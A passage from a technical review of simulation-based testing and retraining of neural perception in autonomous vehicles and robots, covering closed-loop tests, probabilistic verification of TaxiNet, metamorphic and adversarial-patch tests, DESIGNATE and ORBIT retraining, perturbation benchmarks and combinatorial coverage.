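A picture that looks right to people may still differ from what a real camera would record, and a neural network may respond to slight noise or blur that people overlook. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) compares pairs of frames, one from a real car's camera and one from a simulator that copies the camera's path. Three networks, which predict steering, drivable road and lane lines, process both frames without retraining. Differences in their responses can show whether the simulated frame is a good substitute for the real one. This comparison needs a real photograph of the same scene, and none exists of a dust storm that an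 image editor has added to a clear day on Mars.

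## From a perception error to unsafe robot behaviour

A valid test can show that a driving model accelerates towards a green car in one image, but not whether it would hit it, because the camera takes another image a fraction of a second later and other software may correct the mistake. To find out, testers use *closed-loop tests*, in which the model's outputs move the robot and so affect the images the model receives next.

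### Five missed images

A delivery robot that travels at 2 m/s and takes 10 images a second moves 20 cm between images. If its perception model misses an obstacle in one image and detects it in the next, the robot travels 20 cm further before detecting it, which rarely matters. If the model misses the obstacle in five consecutive images, the robot travels 1 metre further.

Suppose the obstacle comes into view 2.5 metres ahead, the software and brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, and the robot then slows down by 2 m/s every second. It covers 0.4 metres before braking and 1 metre while braking, so it needs 1.4 metres to stop. After five misses it has 1.5 metres left and stops 10 cm short of the obstacle. After six it has 1.3 metres left and hits the obstacle at about 0.6 m/s.

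A collision therefore takes six misses in a row. If the model misses the obstacle in 10% of images, the probability of this depends on how the misses are related:

| Relation between misses | Probability of missing the first six images |
|---|---|
| Each miss is independent of the others | 0.1⁶, or one in a million |
| After a miss, the model misses the next image 80% of the time | 0.1 × 0.8⁵, or 3.3% |
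| The model misses an obstacle in every image or in none | 10% |

All three models have the same error rate on single images. Failures caused by semantic variations probably resemble those in the lower rows, since a green car stays green across images, whereas random sensor noise changes from one image to the next.

Many robots use a *tracker*, software that links detections over time. It may keep tracking an object for half a second after the model loses it, but it cannot track an obstacle that the model has never detected. Trackers also often wait for several detections before confirming an object, so that one ghost object does not make the robot brake. If this robot waited for three detections, it would travel another 40 cm and could tolerate only three misses.

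A second sensor helps most if it fails at different times from the first. If a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, each miss 10% of obstacles independently, they both miss the same obstacle 1% of the time. Thick dust can impair both sensors at once, so this figure could approach 10%.

Steering errors can build up through the robot's own motion. A network that steers slightly too far to the right moves the robot towards the edge of its lane, where the camera's view may be rare in the training data, so the next error may be larger. Robot arms have a similar problem. In physical trials of *MAGMA-GEN* (2026), a method for teaching robots to recover from mistakes, failures often came from long sequences of perception and manipulation errors that accumulated until the software lost track of its task or the robot could no longer recover. The best of three training methods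 succeeded in 15 of 30 trials.

### Restyling a simulator while the car drives

Driving simulators let testers study this feedback safely, but they offer only a few kinds of weather and scenery. Before DILLEMA, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) added more in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*. The simulator renders a camera image, a generator restyles it as, say, a desert or a night scene, and the driving network outputs a steering command based on the restyled image. The simulator then moves the car, with its physics unchanged, and renders the next image.

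The comparison covered three ways of restyling images. *Instruction editing* redraws the whole image from a written command. *Inpainting* keeps the road's pixels and repaints everything else. *Inpainting with refinement* does the same, then lightly redraws the whole image so that the road blends in.

A *semantic validator* checks whether the road keeps its shape when an image is restyled. A segmentation network marks the road in the original and restyled images, and the validator scores the similarity of the marked roads from 0 to 1. It rejects any restyled image that scores below 0.9. In a survey of 108 image pairs, people reached a clear verdict on 87. Of these, the validator accepted 51, including three that people judged invalid, and rejected 16 that people judged valid. Baresi and colleagues report the three wrongly accepted images as 3% of all the images, but they are 5.9% of those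 accepted.

The diffusion models took between 0.9 and 2.2 seconds per image, and their output could be inconsistent from one image to the next. Baresi and colleagues therefore used the diffusion models' images to train smaller, faster networks, one for each style and method. These networks took 12 milliseconds per image and lengthened a test run by about 2%, from 15.7 to 16.0 minutes. However, the survey covered the diffusion models' images, not the faster networks' images.

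The team tested four lane-keeping networks in nine styles. In 108 simulated drives, the cars left their lane or hit something 600 times. Each restyling method accounts for a third of the drives but not for a third of the failures:

| Restyling method | Failures | Images the validator rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 411 | About 48% |
| Inpainting | 97 | Under 1% |
| Inpainting with refinement | 92 | 12% |

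More than two-thirds of the failures thus came from instruction editing, whose images people rated the least realistic. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that poor realism may have misled the networks. They report that their method revealed 20 times as many failures as the simulator's own conditions, which produced 31. Refined inpainting, which people rated the most realistic, revealed about three times as many. Both ratios also depend on how many drives the testers ran in each set of conditions.

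The number of failures also depended on the style. Dust storms, forests and night scenes caused 363 failures, while sunny, summer and afternoon scenes caused 69. The team left out rain and snow because a slippery road changes how a car should steer, and the method changes only the camera images.

They also ran a preliminary test on simulated city streets in CARLA with InterFuser, driving software that uses three cameras and a lidar. Here the validator also checked pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights. InterFuser committed no infractions in the original scenes, but in the restyled ones it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles. Restyling three larger images at a time raised the overhead to 20%.

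The red-light figure needs a further check because the validator compares the areas that traffic lights occupy, so it could accept a light whose colour had faded or changed. The lidar data were unaltered, so the lidar worked as well in a generated dust storm as in clear air. This could make the software look safer than it would be in real dust.

### From a confusion matrix to a probability of leaving the taxiway

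A closed-loop simulation shows what happened on particular drives. A mathematical model of the robot can account for all possible sequences of perception errors, but only if someone has measured how likely each error is.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, did this for TaxiNet, a network Boeing developed for an experimental system to steer aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate how far the plane is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. Watson and colleagues divided the possible distances into five bands and the headings into three, which gives 15 states. A 16th state, the error state, means the plane is more than 8 metres from the centreline or more than 35 degrees off course.

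They then made separate *confusion matrices* for bright and dark images, tables that count how often the network reported each possible state for each true state. When the plane was on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet reported both position and heading correctly in 964 bright images and reported one particular heading error in 44. In dark images, it was correct 499 times and reported the same heading error 621 times. A controller that acted on these false reports would keep correcting a deviation that did not exist.

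The next step is to turn each row of counts into probabilities. For a lighting condition *e*, the probability that the plane moves from state *s* to state *s*′ in one step is

*P*ₑ(*s*, *s*′) = Σ *α*ₑ(*y* | *s*)

where *α*ₑ(*y* | *s*) is the probability that TaxiNet reports *y* when the true state is *s*. The sum covers every report *y* that would make the controller steer the plane from *s* to *s*′. These probabilities form another table, and multiplying it by itself 20 times over gives the probabilities after 20 steps. The model keeps a plane in the error state once it gets there, so the final probability of that state includes errors at any earlier step.

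For example, suppose the plane is in state *s* and TaxiNet outputs the correct state 90% of the time, a heading error to the left 7% of the time and a heading error to the right 3% of the time. If only the error to the right would make the controller steer the plane over the limit, the probability of a violation in the next step is 3%, even though the perception error rate is 10%.

Watson and colleagues combined 20-step stretches of bright and dark conditions. The results below give the highest possible probability of error, assuming the plane has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead.

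| Lighting in the two stretches | Probability of reaching the error state |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One matrix for bright and dark images together | 30.7% |

Using one matrix for all the images would overstate the risk in bright conditions tenfold and understate it in the dark. Separate matrices also show that darkness is slightly more dangerous in the first stretch than in the second, probably because it leaves the plane off-centre when the second stretch begins.

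For longer journeys, they prove a rule that avoids calculating every sequence. Suppose that every possible stretch has an error probability of at most *ε* from a certain range of starting conditions, and that a plane that avoids the error state is back in that range at the end. The error probability over *k* stretches is then at most

1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵏ

For bright stretches, *ε* = 0.01 and the limit after ten stretches is 9.6%. Watson and colleagues proved the rule with *ε* = 0.306 for any mixture of bright and dark stretches, which gives a limit of 84% after five. They warn against taking the high error probabilities at face value because their model simplifies the real system. The calculations also come from a collection of images and a model of the plane, not from physical taxiing trials.

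### What the calculation assumes

The most doubtful assumption is that TaxiNet's output depends only on the current state and lighting, so that, given these, errors in successive images are independent. If a worn centreline causes an error in one image, it may also cause errors in many of the images that follow. As with the delivery robot, this could make a dangerous run of errors far more likely than the model predicts. Where a single error is enough to cause harm, such clustering would make harm less likely than predicted, because the same number of errors would be concentrated in fewer journeys.

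The calculation also treats every position within a band as equivalent. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in an automatic braking system. If a detector finds 99% of obstacles 10 metres away but only 81% of those 20 metres away, a single figure of 90% for the whole band would be too optimistic at the far end. Limited data also add uncertainty, since 90 detections in 100 images do not prove a detection rate of 90%.

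Cleaveland and colleagues replace each probability with a range wide enough to allow for both problems, then calculate the worst result those ranges allow. In their experiments, including one with an object detector in CARLA, the resulting risk estimates were conservative, while those from simpler models were not. Their model still assumes that perception and the controller have no memory, so it leaves out trackers and errors that persist over time. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and Turnquist, 2025) also finds that perception error varies significantly with the system's state, and uses this to calculate tighter limits on the error.

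Semantic testing could supply confusion matrices for conditions that nobody has photographed, but the test images would have to represent each condition fairly, and images chosen by a search do not. The calculation also needs the true state for every image, which a simulator can provide but an edited photograph often cannot.

### Robot arms that follow written instructions

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick the apple", and produces the movements of a robot. Checking only whether the robot ends up holding the apple would overlook a collision or a needlessly long path. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, therefore compared the path of the robot's hand before and after five kinds of change:

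| Change | Expected effect on the path |
|---|---|
| Replace the verb with a synonym, such as "grab" | Almost none |
| Add an irrelevant object | Almost none |
| Change the brightness slightly | Almost none |
| Tell the robot not to do the task | A clear change, or no movement |
| Move the target object | A change in proportion to the move |

They used the *Fréchet distance* to compare two paths. If two people each walk one of the paths without turning back, holding opposite ends of a cord, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest cord that lets them both finish.

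They tested five models on two robots, the Google Robot and the WidowX arm, in four tasks that involved picking up or placing objects. Both robots were simulated, and there were no physical tests. Starting from 1,864 tasks that the models had completed, they made one test for each change, or 9,320 pairs of runs. They counted failures with three different limits on the distance between paths:

| Limit | Relation broken, task completed | Relation broken, task failed | Relation held, task failed |
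|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 3,527 | 3,655 | 640 |
| 20 cm | 1,991 | 2,519 | 1,776 |
| 30 cm | 882 | 1,418 | 2,877 |

(The paper prints 8,882 for the lower left figure, but its total of 5,177 failures implies 882.)

The first column contains behaviour that a check of the final result would miss. Two experts examined a sample of 192 failures and found that the metamorphic tests had often revealed collisions, unstable movements and roundabout paths. The last column contains failures that a comparison of paths would miss, since a robot can follow nearly the same path and still drop the apple. Adding an irrelevant object was the most disruptive change in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task at the 30 cm limit. But the object stood only 10 cm from the target, so some small detours may have been sensible.

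The overall failure rates are weak evidence of how unreliable the models are. Valle and colleagues set the three limits at roughly the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of distances in a preliminary analysis, so about 80%, 50% and 20% of the distances would exceed them almost by definition. The relations failed in 77%, 48% and 25% of tests at those limits. An engineer could instead derive a limit from the task, such as the clearance between the arm and a glass on the table.

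Because the tests start only from successful runs, some failures may also be due to chance. A model that completes a task half the time by luck would fail half of the repeat runs even if nothing had changed. Valle and colleagues used the same initial scenes for each comparison but did not report how much the robot's path varies when the instruction and scene both stay the same. Without this control, we cannot tell how many failures the changes caused.

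### Comparing a simulated rover with a real one

In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (October 2026) tested a LeoRover, a wheeled robot that follows a track marked with coloured tape. A neural network turns each camera image into a forward speed and a rate of turn. They looked for noise patterns that would make the robot leave the track, first in simulation and then on the real rover. These patterns are not semantic variations, but the study directly compares simulated and physical failures.

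Each pattern consists of up to ten round patches and covers less than 10% of the image. The search looks for patterns that change the steering as much as possible while altering few pixels. It places patches where they are likely to have most effect, using *Integrated Gradients*, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to the network's output. To avoid patterns that work on only one image, it tests each pattern on 51 images chosen to represent a collection of 16,048.

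In the median run of the full search, 70% of the resulting patterns drove the simulated rover off the track, compared with 57.5% without guidance from Integrated Gradients and 50% when the search used only one image. The other 30% left the rover on the track, even though the search had selected them partly for their effect on the steering. Some of these patterns were small, but the result agrees with Sohail and colleagues' warning that a large change in the network's output need not make the robot fail.

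For the physical test, they chose 30 patterns that had caused simulated failures and 30 that had not, and ran each one once on the real rover. They had simulated each pattern twice and compared both results with the physical run, which gives 120 comparisons from 60 physical runs:

| Result in simulation | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Left the track | 58 | 3 |
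| Stayed on | 28 | 31 |

Simulated failures predicted physical ones well, as 58 of 61 (95%) recurred on the real rover. This is better than chance, but it should be compared with a baseline of 72%, since 43 of all 60 patterns made the real rover fail. Simulated successes predicted physical ones much less well. In 28 of 59 comparisons (47%), a pattern that had seemed harmless in simulation drove the real rover off the track.

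Sohail and colleagues also report that simulation detected 67% of the physical failures. This figure depends on their choosing equal numbers of simulated failures and successes. If 70% of all generated patterns failed in simulation and the rates in the table held for all of them, simulation would have detected about 82%. The 47% is specific to patterns generated to disturb the steering and should not be applied to ordinary images.

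Differences in track shape may explain some of the failures that the simulation missed. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the real one had tighter turns that gave the rover less room to recover. Simulating the real track would help to separate the effect of its shape from errors in the simulator. Among the patterns that caused failures on both tracks, those that did so sooner in simulation also tended to do so sooner on the real rover (correlation 0.62).

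### What simulation can predict

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) divides the difference between simulation and reality into many separate gaps. For example, a simulator may reproduce the camera well but get the friction wrong. A test can therefore transfer to reality for one requirement but not for another. Baresi and colleagues' images may be realistic enough to test whether a network recognises the road at night, but we cannot use their simulator to predict how the car would behave on ice.

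Simulation can still help engineers choose between designs. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that simulation can rank robot control programs much as real tests do, although researchers rarely measure whether an individual simulated success transfers. For one method of generating robot programs, the reported success rate on real robots was 51.1% of the rate in simulation. The simulated and real tests were not matched, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. If the same ratio applied to two programs that succeeded 80% and 60% of the time in simulation, their real success rates would be about 41% and 31%, so the simulator would have ranked them correctly but greatly overstated both rates.

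The choice of tests can also favour one design in a comparison. Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, searched for arrangements of obstacles that would defeat the navigation software of ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot. The first version completed 40.3% of the simulated missions, and a newer one completed 71.2%. But the obstacles were chosen to defeat the first version, so the newer one may have had an advantage, as with the laptop robot's detectors. The failures also included missions that ended because a safety function stopped the robot close to an obstacle, which may have prevented a collision.

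Starting from a real journey can make simulated tests more realistic. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) does this with recorded drone flights. A search adjusts the simulated obstacles until the simulated drone follows nearly the same path as in the recording, then varies them to create harder tests. The match with the real flight supports the realism of the initial simulation, but this support weakens as the obstacles are moved further from their initial arrangement.

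The same work found that unusual navigation patterns, such as signs of indecision about which way to fly, preceded up to 89% of a drone's unsafe states. Software that detects these patterns warned of unsafe states up to 50 seconds in advance, which may be enough time for the drone to stop or a person to take over. Even in the best case, about one in nine unsafe states had no such pattern before it.

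## What retraining on the failures has gained

Warnings and safety stops can limit the harm from a perception error, but developers also want to remove the error. They usually do this by retraining the model on the images it got wrong. They collect these images, discard the invalid ones, label the rest correctly and add them to the original training images. Then they train the model again and repeat the tests. The new model will also fail on some images, so they can go through this process many times.

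A higher score after retraining on the failures might come from more training or more images of any kind. Developers need to compare the retrained model with a second copy, trained for just as long on the same number of extra images not chosen for difficulty. If the model retrained on failures reaches 90% and the second copy 87%, the failures contributed three points, however low the score was before retraining.

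Both copies also need a test set from another source. If the same generator supplies the training and test images, the model may just fit the generator's style. DILLEMA's segmentation network, for example, gained more than twice as much on generated driving scenes as on the originals.

Developers should also retest what the model could already do, because retesting only the earlier failures cannot show whether it now fails where it used to succeed. *Pose6DAug* (2026), which swaps objects in the recordings used to train robot arms, therefore repeats all its test runs, including those that had succeeded. These runs revealed that one rival method had lowered success with unfamiliar objects from 36.9% to 33.3%.

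### DESIGNATE

Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, ran several of these checks on a method called DESIGNATE. They first used it on a segmentation model for street scenes, trained on the Cityscapes photographs. It works as follows:

1. The AirSim simulator places the car at a chosen position and angle and produces a map of the scene in which every pixel has its correct label.
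2. A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) turns the map into a realistic picture. A GAN is a pair of networks that train against each other, one making pictures and the other trying to tell them from real ones. This one learned from Cityscapes, so a simulated American suburb comes out looking like a European street.
3. The model under test labels the picture, and software compares the result with the map.
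4. A genetic algorithm picks new positions and angles. It favours pictures that the model handles badly and that differ from those it has already found.

The simulator supplies the labels, so nobody has to label the failures by hand. The weak point is the GAN, which may leave out a car that is on the map. The model would then appear to have missed the car, and the search would favour the picture. DESIGNATE therefore discards a picture if the model does much better on the simulator's own image of the same scene. Attaoui and colleagues accept that this filter may miss some bad pictures. The filter could also discard genuine failures that appear only in the realistic version.

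The model's score is its *intersection over union*, or overlap, which is the number of pixels that are "car" in both the correct labels and the model's output, divided by the number that are "car" in either. If a car covers 1,000 pixels and the model labels 900 of them as car, along with 100 pixels of road, the overlap is 900/1,100, or 0.82.

They retrained with up to 900 pictures added to the 2,975 original training photographs, then measured the overlap on 500 real photographs from Cityscapes. They repeated this ten times for each method. The last column of the table gives the 5th percentile, the score that the worst 5% of photographs do not exceed.

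| Training | Median overlap | Average overlap | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Longer training on the original photographs | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Photographs with altered weather (TACTIC) | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Random GAN pictures | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| DESIGNATE without the diversity goal | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| DESIGNATE without the GAN | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
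| Near-identical pairs, one handled wrongly (DeepJanus) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| DESIGNATE | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.34 |

The reported gain of eight percentage points is a rise in the median score from 0.82 to 0.90. Training on random pictures from the same GAN raised the median by three points, so the search contributed about five. The improvement on the worst photographs is more impressive, because at least one photograph in 20 scored zero with every other training set.

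Training on varied failures can improve a model more than training on the hardest ones. Without the diversity goal, the search found harder images (median overlap 0.67, against 0.77 for the full method), but training on them gained only half as much. Variety also helped in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), where models trained on mixed-density fog did about as well as models trained on a third more images of single-density fog.

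Attaoui and colleagues also conclude that realistic images are better for retraining than raw simulator images. Removing the GAN from DESIGNATE lowered the median from 0.90 to 0.86, which supports this. But when they added the same GAN to DeepJanus, the median fell slightly, from 0.87 to 0.86, so realism does not always help.

The conclusion that changing the weather is a poor basis for retraining is weaker still. In two of TACTIC's five kinds of weather, rain and daytime snow, the altered pictures no longer showed any cars. If the retraining used those pictures, their labels were wrong.

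Because the test photographs are real, this gain is better evidence than a gain on generated images would be. But the photographs come from Cityscapes, the same dataset the GAN learned from. Testing on photographs from another camera or country would show whether the model had improved on streets in general or only on Cityscapes.

### Mars, with and without labels

The second model tested was a terrain model for Mars rovers, developed in a project with the European Space Agency. Attaoui and colleagues built a simple Mars simulator, trained the GAN on AI4Mars and tested the retrained models on 966 real images. The median overlap, now averaged over all kinds of terrain, rose from 0.44 to 0.53. It reached 0.47 with longer training on the original images and 0.49 with retraining on random GAN images.

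This time, retraining with DESIGNATE also lowered the best scores. The minimum score among the top quarter of images fell from 0.77 to 0.69, while the average rose only from 0.49 to 0.53. The new images probably did not cause the drop, since longer training alone lowered that minimum further, to 0.63. A rover's operators would want to know that the model had become worse on the terrain it used to handle best, which the median does not show.

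DESIGNATE needs a simulator that can label its own images, and many cannot. For example, PANGU, which space companies use widely, draws detailed planetary surfaces but does not label them. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (Attaoui and Pastore, 2025) presents ORBIT, a version of DESIGNATE that searches without labels. It relies on signs that the model is probably wrong. The most effective sign came from a metamorphic relation, in which ORBIT mirrors the picture and checks whether the model's output is mirrored too. The other signs were sensitivity to slight noise, unusual activity inside the network, and disagreement between repeated runs with parts of the network switched off.

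ORBIT needs no labels during the search, but engineers still have to label the resulting pictures by hand before retraining the model, and each run produced several hundred. On the real Mars images, the retrained models reached a median overlap of 0.49 to 0.51, depending on the sign used and the GAN. This is at most four points more than longer training achieved and two more than random pictures did, so a team would have to decide whether the gain justified the labelling.

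Attaoui and Pastore argue that ORBIT makes the model safer because it improves the worst cases. The 5th percentile was about 0.20 with ORBIT, compared with 0.11 with random images. But longer training on the original images had already raised it from 0.01 to 0.17, so most of the improvement required no new images.

### A benchmark of 38 perturbations

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, asked whether image changes that take little computation and are often unrealistic could prepare a model for realistic ones. They collected 38 types of perturbation from earlier research, including noise, blur, artificial snow, black patches and swapped colours. They rejected five that could make the scene invalid, such as rotation, and one that took too long to compute while a car was driving. They applied the other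 32 at five strengths and set the maximum just below the point where they could no longer understand the scene.

They tested two systems. The first, SegFormer, labels every pixel in rendered street scenes. The second, DAVE-2, turns a camera image into steering and speed commands, which they tested in closed loop on ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. A drive failed if the car left the road or took more than 200 seconds. These are some of the results, averaged over the five strengths:

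| Perturbation | SegFormer overlap | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Artificial snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Swapped or inverted colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

Impulse noise was one of the two most damaging perturbations for SegFormer but hardly ever stopped DAVE-2 from finishing. Snow was less damaging to SegFormer but often stopped DAVE-2 from finishing in Udacity. The two networks do different jobs, so these results do not directly compare one model's errors with their consequences. Still, it would be unwise to choose perturbations for a driving test by how much they affect a segmentation score. Results also differed greatly between simulators, even with the same network design. Lambertenghi and colleagues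 suspect that the cars' physics explains this, because Udacity simulates wheel friction while Donkey Car moves the car directly.

The claim that all the perturbations exposed failures is too strong. Zigzag lines caused no failed drives and did not lower SegFormer's score, though they made DAVE-2's steering less steady.

They then retrained both systems on perturbed images and tested them in simulated weather. SegFormer's overlap rose from 0.365 to 0.520 in fog and from 0.385 to 0.650 in rain. The rain result is the more interesting one because the perturbations included an imitation of fog but none of rain. In clear weather the overlap rose from 0.663 to 0.718. (The text says 0.78, but the results table gives 0.718.)

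The extra images came from a street that was new to SegFormer, and no control model was trained on unaltered images of that street, so some of the gain may come from the new scenery. Even if the scenery explains all 5.5 points gained in clear weather and added as much in rain, the perturbations would still account for about 21 of the 26.5 points gained in rain.

While DAVE-2 drove on two new roads using perturbed images, a conventional controller that knew the route recorded the commands it would have given. These commands served as the labels for retraining, so no manual labelling was needed. The team then tested the retrained model on other roads in seven kinds of bad weather or poor light.

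DAVE-2 appears to have completed 34 of 98 drives before retraining and 73 afterwards. In clear weather, it went from completing nine of 14 roads to 11. These counts assume 14 roads per condition, which fits the reported success rates, although Lambertenghi and colleagues mention 15. In the darkest condition they report a rise from 5% to 85%, but they list only seven failures, so the 5% is probably a misprint for 50%. The total of 34 uses the 50% figure.

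Retraining also made the steering less steady in seven of the eight conditions, and in clear weather jitter more than doubled, from 2.3% to 5.2%. Lambertenghi and colleagues treat this as a drawback of retraining. The increase may partly be an artefact of measuring jitter only on completed drives. The retrained model completed more roads, and the additional ones were probably harder to drive smoothly. Comparing jitter on the roads that both versions completed would show whether this is the case.

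### Gains on real photographs and real robots

Some newer studies measure how training on generated images affects real-world performance, though most choose their variations in advance instead of taking them from failed tests. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) used a diffusion model to add fog, night, rain and snow to training images, then tested the detectors on real driving photographs. Faster R-CNN, an older type of detector, benefited most, and the faster YOLO detectors gained less. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) included two useful controls, a separate score for clear weather and a model trained on real bad weather as an upper limit. Its best results with synthetic weather came from a version that did not use diffusion.

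*Augmentron* (Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-controlled result on a physical robot. The study used 1,793 recordings of a robot putting a cup on a saucer, folding a towel and placing a flower in a vase. In half of them, software replaced the table surface or the surroundings and left the robot and the objects unchanged. One copy of the model trained on the original recordings and another on the mixture of original and altered ones, with equal amounts of data and training.

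With irrelevant objects on the table, success rose from 18.0% to 45.3% over 150 physical runs. It rose from 50.7% to 67.3% on an unfamiliar steel surface and from 66.7% to 76.7% in normal conditions. However, success at the cup task in normal conditions fell from 86% to 72%. This drop of seven runs out of 50 could be chance, but a robot used only for cups might have become worse. Tandon and colleagues trained only one model for each recipe, so they cannot say how much the results would vary between training runs.

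*GreenWAM* (2026), a model for controlling robot arms, comes closer to the repair loop. Its developers varied one scene feature at a time and found that a new background lowered success by 12% and a different table height by 8%. They then added recordings with replaced backgrounds, which raised success in randomised scenes by 13.1% and left it unchanged in the normal scene. They did not expect this method to fix the table-height problem, because a higher table requires different arm movements and the edited recordings contain only the old ones. Semantic tests may therefore expose failures that image editing cannot repair.

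The table brings together the main gains. The fifth column gives the result of longer training without the new images, where somebody measured it.

| System | Images added | Metric | Before and after | Longer training only | Measured on real images? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DESIGNATE, streets | GAN pictures found by search | Median overlap for cars | 0.82 to 0.90 | 0.84 | Yes |
| DESIGNATE, Mars | GAN pictures found by search | Median overlap, all terrain | 0.44 to 0.53 | 0.47 | Yes |
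| ORBIT, Mars | GAN pictures found without labels | Median overlap, all terrain | 0.44 to 0.49–0.51 | 0.47 | Yes |
| SegFormer, fog | Perturbed street scenes | Average overlap | 0.365 to 0.520 | Not measured | No, rendered |
| SegFormer, rain | Perturbed street scenes | Average overlap | 0.385 to 0.650 | Not measured | No, rendered |
| DAVE-2, bad weather or light | Perturbed drives | Drives completed | 35% to 74% | Not measured | No, simulated |
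| Augmentron, irrelevant objects | Recordings with new surroundings | Tasks completed | 18.0% to 45.3% | 18.0% (equal data and training) | Yes, physical robot |

None of these figures measures accidents. A search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study in which retraining on semantic test failures reduced accidents, human interventions or missed obstacles in operation. The nearest results come from other kinds of retraining. In *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026), a sidewalk robot needed 52.1% fewer interventions per unit of distance after its developers adjusted it to human preferences, but the routes totalled only about 2.8 km. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a four-legged robot collided in ten of 20 indoor runs before further training by trial and error, and in six of 20 afterwards. With so few runs, this difference could easily be due to chance.

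*FailureGen* (2026) adds generated videos of failed robot tasks to the training data of models that judge whether a task succeeded. It measures the share of failures these models recognise in real recordings, which is closer to measuring missed obstacles. That share rose in five of six comparisons and did not change in the sixth, but the models had also received more training data than those they were compared with.

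### Why better accuracy may not mean fewer accidents

An overlap score can improve even if the model detects no more cars. Suppose 100 photographs each show one car. The model finds 98 of them with an overlap of 0.80 and misses two, so its average is 0.784. After retraining, it outlines the 98 cars more exactly, with an overlap of 0.88, but still misses the same two. The average rises nearly eight points to 0.862, yet a robot that would have hit one of the missed cars will still hit it. DESIGNATE did better than this, since its 5th percentile also improved, but its worst photograph still scored zero after retraining.

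Better perception also prevents only the failures that perception causes. *Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans* (2025) analysed why an indoor robot failed to reach its destination. In the real world, 60% of the causes identified were wrong or missed detections, and none were in the planning and control software. In simulation, the shares were 43% and 29% respectively. These percentages rest on few causes (the real-world figures fit a total of 15), but they show how a simulator can mislead developers about what to repair first.

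How much retraining helps in deployment also depends on the robot's operational profile, since a small loss in clear weather could outweigh a large gain in fog if the robot rarely encounters fog.

Retraining also makes some of the earlier evidence obsolete. It changes weights throughout the network, so the new model may fail tests that the old one passed. The failures used for training can no longer serve as independent tests. Each version therefore needs a new search, as the laptop robot's screw detectors did.

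Researchers could measure how retraining affects operation by driving the old and new versions over the same routes in the same conditions and counting how often a person has to take over. They would need to drive far enough in fog, dust and glare to see a difference, with a safety driver who does not know which version is running.

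## What can be said about variations that were not tested

Developers can test a model under only a tiny fraction of the conditions it might meet, however often they retest it after retraining. *Coverage* methods spread a limited number of tests over the possible variations, so that testers know which kinds of combination they have tried. *Certification* methods prove that the model's output stays the same over a whole range of variation, including untested values.

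### Counting combinations

Suppose a tester lists ten features, such as the weather, the time of day and the colour of the vehicle in front, and allows four values for each. That makes 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. An image editor that took ten seconds per image would need four months to produce one of each.

*Combinatorial testing* has the more modest goal of including every pair of values from different features in at least one test. Ten features with four values each form 45 pairs of features, and each pair of features has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 720 pairs of values to cover. Each test sets all ten features and so covers 45 pairs of values. Covering all 720 takes at least 16 tests, and in practice somewhat more because some pairs repeat across tests.

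The method assumes that most failures depend on only one or two features. If a model fails only on green trucks in dust, a test set that covers every pair of feature values may still miss the failure. Ten features have 7,680 combinations of three values, and each test covers 120 of them, so 30 tests cover fewer than half.

Testing a pair of settings once is also weaker evidence for a neural network than for ordinary software, where the same settings usually trigger the same fault. Mozumder and colleagues' driving model failed in 25.5% of tests with green trucks, so a single test with a green truck would have missed the problem about three times in four.

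### Covering what a generator has learned

Instead of asking somebody to list the features, Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024), in *CIT4DNN*, take them from a generator. They train a *variational autoencoder*, which compresses and rebuilds images much as the networks in DAIV and SelfOracle do. The set of all possible compressed images, each a short list of numbers, is called the *latent space*. Training makes the numbers follow a bell curve around zero, so the tester can calculate how unusual any list is. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, in *Input Distribution Coverage*, had already used this space to measure how thorough an existing test set was. CIT4DNN uses it to make new tests:

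1. It divides the range of each number into 20 intervals that are equally likely to occur.
2. It builds a list of interval combinations in which every feasible combination for any three of the numbers appears at least once.
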